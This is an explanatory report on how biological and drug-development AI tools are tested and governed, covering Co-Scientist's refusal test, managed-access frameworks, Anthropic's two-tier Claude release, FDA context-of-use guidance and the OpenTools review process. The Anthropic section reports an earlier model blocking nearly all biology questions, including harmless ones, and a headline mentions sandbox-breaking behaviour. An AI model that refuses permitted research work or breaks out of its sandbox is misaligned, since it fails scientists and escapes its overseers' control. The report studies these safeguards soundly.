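*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports an actual test of whether Co-Scientist rejects dangerous or unethical research goals and accepts safe ones. The researchers used language models to put together 1,200 dangerous or unethical goals on 40 topics, along with slightly over 2,000 safe ones. They report that Co-Scientist "successfully passed all checks", but call the analysis preliminary. The test covers only the goals that users type in, and not another risk the paper lists, that a safe goal could lead Co-Scientist to an unsafe hypothesis.

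IsoDDE is the least public system. The joint statement describes how a special unit would run it for governments and non-profits during an outbreak, but includes no safety test of it. Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) only refers readers to that statement. The company may have tested IsoDDE and kept the results private for commercial reasons, or because they would help an attacker. An outside reviewer should record that these announcements contain no test result for IsoDDE, without assuming that it passed or failed.

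### What the models can share

A common process saves work only where the same material is useful for more than one model. Google DeepMind does not publish a breakdown of which material this is, so the division below is an inference from what the models do.

| Step | Done once for all models | Repeated for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who might attack, and which steps they find hard | Which of those steps this model makes easier |
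| Evaluations | Contacts with experts, secure computers, test software | The test itself, and the comparison with tools already available |
| Mitigations | Lists of dangerous sequences, a system for vetting users | Choosing safeguards and measuring their false alarms and misses |
| Monitoring | Log storage, trained investigators | Learning what normal use looks like |

Griffin and colleagues support the right-hand column, writing that AlphaFold is neither a language model nor a protein design tool, and so needs its own approach to biosecurity. Co-Scientist can reuse more of the work on Gemini because both take requests in ordinary language, but Lee and colleagues' results with science agents are a good reason to test Co-Scientist's refusals again.

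The savings favour large developers. If the shared work takes 2,000 hours a year and each model takes another 300, a company with ten models would spend 5,000 hours, or 500 per model, while a university group with one model would spend 2,300. These figures are invented, but whenever part of the work is fixed, developers with more models spend fewer hours on each.

A mistake in the shared threat model affects every check that relies on it, just as an error in Argonne's shared questions would. If the threat modellers are wrong about which step holds attackers back, the evaluators will look for the wrong ability in all ten models.

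### What an outsider needs to know about a test

A report that a model "passed all checks" gives readers little to verify. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, which model version they tested, how well the model did, what they compared it with, and how they reached their conclusion.

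Some of these questions are useful for Co-Scientist's test, even though it measures a safeguard and STREAM is for capability tests:

| STREAM asks for | Co-Scientist's published safety test |
|---|---|
| Number of test items | 1,200 dangerous goals and slightly over 2,000 safe ones |
| How the developers made and checked the items | Made with language models, with no quality checks described |
| An example item and response | None |
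| What result would indicate a problem | Not given |
| Scores, with their uncertainty | "Passed all checks", with no counts |

Because the counts are missing, a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,200 dangerous goals Co-Scientist rejected. If it rejected all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for similar goals is about 0.25%. If "passed" meant rejecting at least 95% of them, it could have accepted as many as 60. Even the 0.25% limit would apply only to goals like those in the test, and a patient attacker might disguise a goal better than a language model did.

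Under STREAM, developers should also report which safeguards were active during a test. Testing a model only with its filters on shows how it normally behaves, but not what it could do for someone who gets past them. Results with and without filters are both useful, but a report that doesn't identify which it contains can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Some details are too sensitive to publish. The Co-Scientist team, for instance, doesn't publish its test questions but offers them on request. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it in their report. This could suit Google DeepMind, which already works with AISI. Outsiders would then have to trust the independent body instead of the company that wants to release the model.

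A high grade under STREAM means only that a developer reported a test well, so a poor test with complete documentation could get one. The standard also fits AlphaFold 3 badly, because Griffin and colleagues did not use a benchmark. An outsider could still ask them similar questions. For example, they don't name the other AI tools in their comparison or say whether any of the 50 experts disagreed with the release.

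### Restricting access instead of testing everything

Testers can't try every request a user might make. If anyone can use a model, the developer has to show that almost nobody could do serious harm with it. If only a few hundred known biologists can use it, the developer can make a narrower claim with less evidence, because there are fewer people to worry about and staff can investigate suspicious use.

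Google DeepMind's safety framework already classes access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment, Axios reports. The company is giving Co-Scientist to selected scientists, including some at US national laboratories. The British government's announcement of a new AI Biosecurity Lab, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, says the company "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models. OpenAI and Anthropic also vet users of their advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

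Restricting access to a tool only partly replaces testing it. A vetted biologist gets the same wrong answers as anyone else, so the tool's accuracy still needs checking. Attackers with enough resources can get round access controls. A RAND study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* therefore recommends combining these controls with systems that detect misuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent might rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

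### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The managed-access framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, is an attempt to set rules that any developer of biological tools could use. They based it on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, followed by a workshop. It matches four levels of risk with two kinds of access:

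| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus and is unlikely to work on others | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
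| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users whose specific project requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At every level above the lowest, API access is one step easier to get than access to the weights. With an API, the developer keeps the weights, so users can't remove the safeguards, and staff can notice an unusual number or pattern of requests.

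The checks on users become stricter in the same way. An identified, legitimate user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To confirm a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or look at government identification, and check that the user has published research or otherwise belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also examine funding documents, for example, or contact a colleague who knows the user's plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that sell synthetic DNA, whose own checks on high-risk orders are stricter.

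Developers without access to biosecurity experts would choose the level themselves. They would compare their tool with a list of misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index, and consider raising its level if they trained it on new experimental data, if it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. This is quick, but it has the same weakness as RAND's planned calculator, since the people who want to release a model also choose its level.

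The framework's limits differ from those developers have placed on some existing models. AlphaFold 3 resembles the example for level 1, which would allow a fully open release. Google restricts commercial use more tightly than that, probably more for business reasons than for biosecurity. Evo 2 resembled the example for level 2 when it came out, so the framework would have let only identified users download it, but anyone could. The Arc Institute has since used a further-trained version to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and Carter and Butchello suggest that laboratory validation of new designs may justify a higher level.

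Vetting also takes time. AlphaGenome had 3,000 users, and checking that many at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Monitoring is harder to do by hand. At a million requests a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms daily.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic has applied the same idea to a single model. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply and pass its vetting. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers in Fable block most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Life scientists can apply for Mythos, which has more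 permissive safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring.

One set of capability tests can therefore support both releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, describes some of these tests. In one exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its second, higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it, which STREAM asks developers to report.

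The rest of the evidence has to differ between the two versions. A safety claim about Fable depends on how well its classifiers resist people who try to trick them, while a claim about Mythos depends more on the vetting and monitoring of its users. A test of the classifiers provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic approves the right organisations.

Separating the versions lets most scientists use the model without applying for access. On a test of general scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards affect biologists most. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones. An August update cut biology requests sent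 to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the two versions' safeguards equally robust.

### Objections to managed access

These restrictions burden honest researchers, some more than others. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One person they interviewed added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

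Carter and Butchello reply that an API can reach more people than a download because its users don't need a powerful computer or much technical skill. They also report calls for flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and a person to review applications instead of an automatic check. Their reply is good for scientists who want predictions, but weaker for those who want to inspect or rebuild the model. Under the framework, peer review and further development are valid reasons for full access, but these scientists still have to apply and wait. Most journals and many funders also expect researchers to publish their data and tools openly, and several of the developers interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

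Small academic groups object that checking email addresses is easy to set up but hard to keep going when students and staff leave every few years, and that the checks for levels 3 and 4 need continuing money and expertise. Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms that would host many groups' models and vet the users, with funders paying for the computing. A platform would spread the fixed costs over many models, much as Google DeepMind can. It could also draw on funders' existing networks, because funders already know which researchers they support. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools.

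Such platforms would be expensive to build and maintain, and scientists abroad might not trust one run by the US government enough to use it. Commercial hosts already offer many biological tools, some with registration or licence agreements, but they did not set up these controls to prevent biological misuse. A group with a high-risk model and no suitable host would have to vet users itself or keep the weights private.

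Nobody can recall weights after publication. Carter and Butchello want developers to consider the risk before training a model, while they can still plan for an API. When developers do share the weights of a model at level 3 or 4, the licence should forbid passing them on. Developers could ask for a signature instead of a click, or let users work with the weights on a protected computer that prevents copying. The protected computer is the stronger measure, because a licence restrains only people who intend to follow it, and a single leak is enough to make the weights public.

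## The US Food and Drug Administration: evidence tied to a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, narrows a safety claim by fixing what the tool is for, whereas managed access limits who may use it. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, sets out how to assess an AI model for one context of use, meaning the specific question that the model's output will help to answer and the weight that the output will carry. A company that follows the method does not have to show that its model performs well in general.

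The method applies to AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. A company might use such a model to replace some animal tests or to process reports of side effects. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page from FDA's drug centre, the centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, an average of more than 60 a year.

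FDA published the draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finalised or changed it by December 2026. The drug centre still listed it as a draft in June 2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* describes it as pending. The delay may continue, since FDA has lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. Bilodeau (2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* as saying it is unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. FDA (2026) said in November that it now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order, so the final version may have a different title.

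Even a final version would not be binding, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law. Context of use is also one of the ten principles in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which the agency wrote with its European counterpart and published in January 2026.

### The seven steps

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home instead.

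1. Define the question of interest. Here it is which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay in hospital.
2. Define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and other measurements taken at the start, and nothing else will determine who goes home.
3. Assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
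4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Most of the work is in the fourth and fifth steps. The company describes the model, explains why it chose that design, and says where the training data came from and why they suit the question. It then tests the finished model on separate data, perhaps from a different trial or hospital system, and reports every score with a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the person and the model together. FDA may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, and for all of it and more if the risk is high.

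The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they run the tests. Discussing them early makes it harder for a company to choose a pass mark to fit the results.

At the seventh step, either the company or FDA can conclude that the evidence is too weak. The company can then add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, or give it more training data. It can also add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. Software can calculate the scores, but people make all of these judgements. A model that passes is adequate only for the use defined in the second step.

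### How risk sets the amount of evidence

FDA adapted its first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Model risk combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely it is. Assessors rate the consequence without considering how the company would use the model, so that a safeguard lowers only the influence. The risk rises with either rating, and there is no formula for combining them.

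For Drug A, the model's output alone determines who goes home, and if it is wrong, someone could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high.

The FDA's other example is a camera system that checks how full each vial of Drug B, an injectable drug, is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

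That rating seems too generous for some faults. If a faulty pump underfills a whole batch, a few measurements will reveal it. But if a fault affects one vial in 1,000, a sample of 50 will include an underfilled vial only about 5% of the time, so the camera is almost the only protection. A second source of evidence reduces the model's influence only if it can catch the same mistakes.

The Drug A model also shows that the same software can need very different amounts of evidence for different uses. The first row below is FDA's example. The other two uses are hypothetical, and so are all the tolerated rates, because FDA doesn't set any.

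| Use of the Drug A model | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Tolerated rate of reactions among "low-risk" people | Test participants needed, with no reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone who goes home | High | High | High | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Supplements a doctor's own examination, which decides who goes home | Low | High | Medium | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Breaks ties over who gets the bed nearest the nurses, while everyone stays | Low | Low | Low | 1 in 10 | 29 |

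The last column gives the number of people, *n*, whom the model must correctly class as low-risk for the company to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the tolerated one, *p*. The reasoning is the same as for the random audit of the Global Risk Index:

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

The model is the same in every row, but the first use needs about 100 times as many participants as the last. Few companies could find 2,995 suitable people for an early trial. Asking a doctor to examine everyone would be much easier, and it is the first remedy FDA lists for a model with too little evidence. It works only if the doctor reaches an independent opinion. If the doctor sees the prediction first and nearly always agrees with it, the model's influence remains high, regardless of what is written in the plan.

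### Qualification: one review for many drug developers

FDA's acceptance of a method in one drug application does not normally carry over to the next. The agency keeps a database of non-animal testing methods that companies have used in past applications, and National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports FDA's warning that a listing is not general approval of the method. FDA may therefore have to consider the same AI tool again for each company that wants to use it.

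Through qualification, FDA reviews a tool once for a stated context of use, and any drug developer may then rely on it for that use. On 8 December 2025, FDA (2025) announced the first AI tool to qualify, AIM-NASH. It helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. Its developer, the Boston company PathAI, now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist.

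Drug trials for MASH depend on how pathologists score liver biopsies. Pathologists grade fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells ("ballooning") and scarring, and even experts often disagree. Trials therefore commonly use two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. AIM-NASH proposes the scores so that a single pathologist can read each biopsy.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had qualified the same tool in February 2025 and published much more detail. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI set acceptance criteria in advance, tested the models on slides that they had not seen in training, and then froze the software before the main validation. That validation compared two sets of scores with the consensus of a panel of pathologists. One set came from pathologists working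 alone and the other from the AIM-NASH process. PathAI measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

If two readers agree on 80% of slides and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1. PathAI used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses.

AIM-NASH was no worse than individual pathologists, within a margin set beforehand, at assessing fat and scarring. It did better than they did on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists disagree most. The validation used more than 1,400 biopsies (PathAI, 2025). These came from four international trials and involved 13,000 separate readings, according to a review article, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*.

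FDA summarises the evidence more cautiously than PathAI does. It found that readings with AIM-NASH matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did, whereas PathAI advertises the tool as being as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The company also points out that the algorithm is perfectly repeatable, and *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a 2024 paper by its developers, reports a kappa of 1 when the algorithm scored the same material again. Its agreement with the expert consensus was only 0.62 to 0.74. Repeatability is valuable in a trial because random disagreement between readers can hide a drug's effect. But the tool also repeats its mistakes, and any that pathologists miss could affect every trial that uses it.

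The permitted use is narrow. Under the European qualification, the tool helps one central pathologist choose participants and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. Laboratories should scan the slides with one scanner, the Aperio AT2. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes a similar use in the United States, with the results supporting accelerated approval. Neither qualification covers diagnosing patients.

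The pathologist still makes the final decision. Under FDA's terms, the pathologist looks at the whole slide as well as the tool's output, accepts or rejects the scores, and takes full responsibility for the interpretation. EMA also expects the pathologist to confirm that the sample is good enough to score and to look for anything else of note. PathAI's clinical validation tested the tool under its intended working conditions, which is better evidence than a test of the algorithm alone. Trial organisers could record how often pathologists reject a score. If pathologists almost never did, even on difficult slides, their review would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

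A drug company that stays within the permitted use does not have to resubmit the evidence about the tool, and FDA's drug centre does not review that evidence again. If qualification took 4,000 hours in total and assessing the tool within a single application took 500, qualification would save time from the ninth application onwards. Qualification therefore suits a tool that many companies want to use for the same purpose, but would be wasted effort for a model that one laboratory built for one project.

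### When the model or the data change

Many uses of AI in drug applications do not raise this problem, because the company runs a fixed model on fixed data and submits the result. A later version of the model does not change that result. But the vial camera might be used in a factory for years. For such cases FDA asks for "life cycle maintenance", meaning planned checks that the model still performs well enough for its use.

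The manufacturer decides in advance which scores to watch, how often to check them and what result should prompt a new test. It keeps the detailed plan in the factory's quality system, where FDA can review it, and summarises it in the application to sell the drug. When the model changes, the manufacturer estimates the effect and repeats the parts of the original assessment that the change has undermined. It should tell FDA about changes that affect performance. The manufacturer and FDA can also agree beforehand on changes that the manufacturer may make without asking.

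The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* describes guidance from August 2025 that lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan must describe the changes, how the manufacturer will make them, and their likely impact. This could help developers who release new versions often, if they can predict what they will change.

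A model can also become less reliable without changing, if the data it receives start to differ from its training data. FDA calls this data drift. For example, if the manufacturer of Drug B switched to slightly darker glass, the camera might measure the fill level incorrectly. The earlier test results would still be valid for the old vials but would provide little evidence about the new ones. The manufacturer could photograph new vials with known volumes and repeat the accuracy test, without having to reconsider the question or the consequence of a mistake. Regular monitoring is meant to detect unexpected drift.

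AIM-NASH has stricter limits. EMA's qualification covers only the frozen version, and a major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, might require PathAI to qualify the tool again. Switching to another scanner would also put a laboratory outside the permitted use, even with identical software. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so drug companies that use an altered version must document even minor changes in their own applications, which brings back some of the work that qualification saved.

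These rules tie the evidence to the version PathAI tested, but they could discourage improvements. EMA received PathAI's submission in June 2023 and adopted its opinion about 20 months later. A developer facing another wait that long might keep an older model in service after building a better one.

### What the method leaves out

The draft excludes drug discovery, the stage when researchers look for promising molecules and biological targets. Scientists use many of the tools in Epoch AI's catalogue at this stage. FDA does not explain the exclusion, but a company still has to test a candidate drug in the laboratory and in people, however it found the molecule. These later tests can expose a bad candidate, but a good one that a faulty model rejected would not reach them. They also do not protect a university group that publishes a wrong prediction.

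The method also doesn't address misuse. FDA defines model risk as the chance that a model's output leads to a wrong and harmful decision, and explicitly not as a danger intrinsic to the model. It mentions cybersecurity only to say that companies should consider it separately. A protein-design program could pass all seven steps because its predictions are highly accurate, and that accuracy could also make it more useful to an attacker.

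Each new use also needs a new assessment. A company can reuse its description of the model and sometimes its test data, but it has to define the question, rate the risk and judge the evidence again. This is manageable for a program that scores liver biopsies but much harder for a general-purpose language model, which a laboratory might use for 50 different tasks in a week.

FDA's device centre is considering another approach for such models. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, summarises the centre's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Because nobody can test every possible input and output, the centre suggests assessing competence, somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. Developers would first test a model's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. The centre is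 also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If adopted, these proposals would relax the link between evidence and a single use. The centre would still rate risk by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, much as the drug guidance does.

The incentive that makes the method work would be difficult to copy outside medicine. Drug companies do the assessment because FDA can refuse their applications, and they remain responsible even when another firm built the tool. A small academic group therefore does not have to foresee every use of its model. But a company that wants to use the model for a high-risk purpose needs details of its training that may be known only to the group. Most developers in Epoch AI's catalogue do not share their training data, so the company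 might be unable to complete the fourth step without the group's help.

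## OpenTools: a review record for each tool an agent can call

FDA's method suits a model that many companies will use for years. Libraries of tools for AI agents hold hundreds of small programs that do things like look up a gene or estimate how well a molecule dissolves, and nobody will spend 20 months assessing each one. In *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) describe a quicker method, which they built into an open-source library called OpenTools. Each tool gets a short record of what the maintainers inspected, which tests they ran and the results, and a person decides whether to accept the tool.

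### How fast the libraries grow

ToolUniverse, a library from Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard, has grown quickly. A June notice, *ToolUniverse* (Zitnik Lab, 2025), announced 211 tools. Three months later, *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 600. The project's home page, *ToolUniverse Documentation* (Zitnik Lab), now advertises over 1,000 scientific resources.

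The project's other pages give conflicting totals. Zitnik Lab's *Available Tools* gives a total of over 600 tools in its introduction but later counts 1,250. Zitnik Lab's *Available Tools Reference* gives a total of more than 1,000 above a table that adds up to 588, and Zitnik Lab's *tooluniverse.tools package* gives 669. None of these pages has a date. The 588-tool table repeats several figures that Gao and colleagues published in 2025, so it is probably old, and 1,250 is the best count available. Calculating what share of the library has passed a check would require a firmer total.

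There are also fewer different things to check than the total suggests. Of the 1,250 tools, 152 look up different parts of official medicine labels. The catalogue gives them all the same type, so they probably share most of their code. In the 2025 count, another 164 tools only returned installation instructions and documentation for scientific software packages.

Before adding a tool, Gao and colleagues try it on sample inputs, including unusual ones, and scientific experts judge the outputs. Software then compares the tool's description with what the tool does and corrects the description. None of these steps is a security scan, and the paper does not report how many tools failed. The library also includes a program that writes new tools from a plain-language description. It scores these tools out of ten for functionality, reliability, maintainability, performance and test coverage, with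 a target of nine, but does not score them for security.

### ToolRosella: tools made from existing code

Scientists have published a lot of useful code that agents cannot easily call. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts such code automatically. A language model turns a user's request into search terms and searches the code-hosting site GitHub for suitable repositories (project folders). It considers up to 50 at a time, ranked mainly by stars, although Kraishan found that stars are almost useless for predicting how many problems an MCP server has. The model then picks a repository that fits the task and has enough code and instructions to run.

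ToolRosella downloads the repository, works out what its functions do, and installs the software packages it needs. A language model then writes an MCP wrapper, the layer of code through which an agent can call the functions. ToolRosella checks that every function named in the wrapper exists, then runs a set of tests on it. If a test fails, the model reads the error messages, plans a repair, and tries again.

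Di and colleagues tried this on 122 repositories from 35 scientific subdisciplines. They compared it with engineers who had the help of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and with the same model working alone in a single attempt:

| Method | Repositories converted | Share of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone, one attempt | 10 | 8.2% |
| ToolRosella, before repair | 41 | 33.6% |
| ToolRosella, after three rounds of repair | 75 | 61.5% |
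| Engineers with the coding model | 110 | 90.2% |

ToolRosella took an average of 7.2 minutes per repository, and the engineers took 31.6. It would make sense to use both, since running ToolRosella on all 122 repositories and giving engineers the 47 it could not convert would take about 39 hours, compared with 64 hours for engineers alone. The saving would be smaller if those 47 were harder than average, or if the 7.2 minutes left out the repair rounds, which the paper does not make clear. Newer models would probably convert more of the repositories.

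Di and colleagues built their full collection of 1,580 tools in much the same way. Engineers completed the repositories that the automatic process could not. Agents with access to the whole collection completed 84.0% of a set of scientific tasks. When the team gave the tools to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, its success rate rose from 1.3% to 77.9%. With gains like these, people will want to use converted tools whether or not anyone has checked them.

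A conversion counts as successful if an agent can call at least three of the repository's functions and get valid outputs. The collection averages 13 tools per repository, so a repository could pass even if most of its tools haven't been shown to work. More importantly, the test checks whether tools work, not whether they are safe. For example, a program could return the correct average of a column of patient data and also send the file to a stranger.

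Di and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose two layers of protection. The first is in the wrapper:

- To protect private data, the wrapper would let a tool open only approved folders and would run it in an isolated container.
- To stop an attacker from slipping in commands, it would check every input before passing it to the underlying program.
- To prevent one job from exhausting a shared computer, it would estimate the job's demands in advance and limit them while it runs.

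The second layer applies when an agent calls a tool. Simple lookups would run automatically, while calls with larger consequences would need an extra check or the user's confirmation.

These measures are reasonable, but the team did not systematically test them or the risks they address. The order of the work is also a concern, because ToolRosella installs and runs a stranger's code to find out whether it works, and none of the eight conversion stages is a security inspection. Whoever runs the conversion is the first person exposed to a malicious repository, unless the container is already in place.

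### From submission to acceptance in OpenTools

OpenTools reverses that order by inspecting first and running the code later. Dang and colleagues observe that an agent can fail in two ways. It may choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs, or it may do everything correctly and get a bad result because the tool is faulty. They think researchers have concentrated on the first and taken the quality of the tools for granted.

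A contributor uploads a Python program, a description and details about its source. A converter then puts the program into the library's standard interface, which specifies what the tool does, its inputs and its outputs. The converter follows fixed rules and uses no language model. If it cannot determine which function an agent should call, it reports an error instead of guessing. It therefore handles fewer programs than ToolRosella might, but it won't produce an interface that the code doesn't support.

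The converter also produces a tool card, a summary that stays with the tool. The card lists the software the tool depends on, the source of its code, the tool's known limitations, any risks found during the inspection, and the results of past tests. An agent's developer can read the card before deciding whether to include the tool.

The next step is static inspection, which examines the code without running it. OpenTools' own analyser looks for code that reads passwords, writes files, uses the network, starts other programs or builds new code as it runs. Four established scanners can add to its findings. Gitleaks and detect-secrets search for passwords and access keys left in the code, while Bandit and Semgrep look for known security mistakes. The report combines the findings, gives the severity and location of each, and hides any passwords. It also lists any scanner that was unavailable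 or crashed, because a report with no findings means little if some scanners never ran.

Many of these findings are not faults. For example, a tool that searches a chemistry database has to use the network. The inspection shows what a program can do, and a maintainer has to judge whether a program of that kind should be able to do it.

The contributor can also ask a language model to summarise the concerns and recommend fixes. The model receives only the cleaned-up findings and the tool's details, not the code. This keeps passwords away from the company that runs the model and makes it harder for a malicious contributor to influence the advice with instructions hidden in the code. But it also means the model has almost no chance of detecting problems the scanners missed.

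The public website never runs an uploaded program. Maintainers run the functional tests on their own computers, and only for tools that satisfy the risk policy, a set of rules about which findings are acceptable. If a scanner misses a problem and an unsafe tool passes, it will run first on a maintainer's machine and could harm that maintainer. Dang and colleagues list better isolation of these tests as future work.

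A human maintainer then reviews the scanners' findings, the test results and any advice from the language model, and decides whether this evidence is good enough to accept the tool into the library. Dang and colleagues say that scanning and advice "cannot guarantee tool correctness or safety". The process also has no step for checking whether a tool could help someone do deliberate harm.

### The reliability record

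Dang and colleagues write the result of a check as a formula:

*R_t(tool) = Evaluate(tool, source, tests, policy)*

*R_t* is the reliability record at time *t*, which contains the tool's version, the static inspection findings, the test results, and whether the tests ran. In the formula, a result depends on four things, and a change in any of them can change the record. If a tool passed in March and failed in June, a maintainer can compare the two records. The code may have changed, someone may have added a harder test, or the maintainers may have tightened the policy. If none of these changed, the cause must be something outside the tool.

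Of the 42 OpenTools tools in the team's experiments, 19 relied on a service that someone else runs and seven on prompts to a language model. All 26 could start to behave differently without any change to their own source code. The other 16 did all their work on the user's computer, but even those may depend on software packages that other people update.

The version in the record matters because many people do not use the latest one. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.3.0*, a copy of one release's notes, lists a fix for a serious flaw in the ToolUniverse tool that runs Python code. The flaw let someone run commands on the server without logging in. According to pepy.tech's *tooluniverse*, a page of download statistics, versions older than 1.3.0 made up at least 20% of downloads in the most recent quarter, though version 1.5.9 was already out. Some of these downloads are automatic,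 and some old versions may not have the flaw. Still, a record that approved "ToolUniverse" without naming the version would mislead a lot of people.

OpenTools also records how each evaluation ended. Dang and colleagues name four states without defining them, but their workflow suggests these meanings:

| State | What happened | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The tests ran to the end | The results apply to this version |
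| Failed | The tool crashed or gave unacceptable answers | Something is wrong with the tool, the test or a service it needs |
| Blocked | The risk policy did not allow the tests | The inspection raised a concern, and nobody knows whether the tool works |
| Not run | Nobody has tried | Nothing |

Merging any of these states would make the library look better or worse than it is. Suppose that of 100 tools, 60 completed their tests with good results, 6 failed, the policy blocked 14 and nobody tested the other 20. Leaving out the last two groups would give a pass rate of 91%, and counting every tool that had not failed as a pass would give 94%, but only 60 tools have evidence in their favour. The 14 blocked tools are the most likely to be dangerous, so leaving them out would hide what a security reviewer wants to see. Counting them as failures would be wrong too, because a contributor might spend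 a week looking for a bug when the real problem was an access key in the code.

### One calculator, from submission to re-test

In an invented example, a chemistry student writes a program that calculates how many grams of a substance to weigh out for a solution. The user enters a chemical formula, a concentration and a volume. For half a litre of table salt solution at 0.1 moles per litre, the answer is 2.92 grams.

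The student uploads the program in March. The converter rejects it at first because the file contains two functions that an agent might call, so the student marks the right one. The inspection then finds an access key left over from an earlier version that looked up atomic masses online. The policy forbids testing a program with an exposed key, so the record is marked "blocked". The student cancels the key, removes it from the code and uploads the file again.

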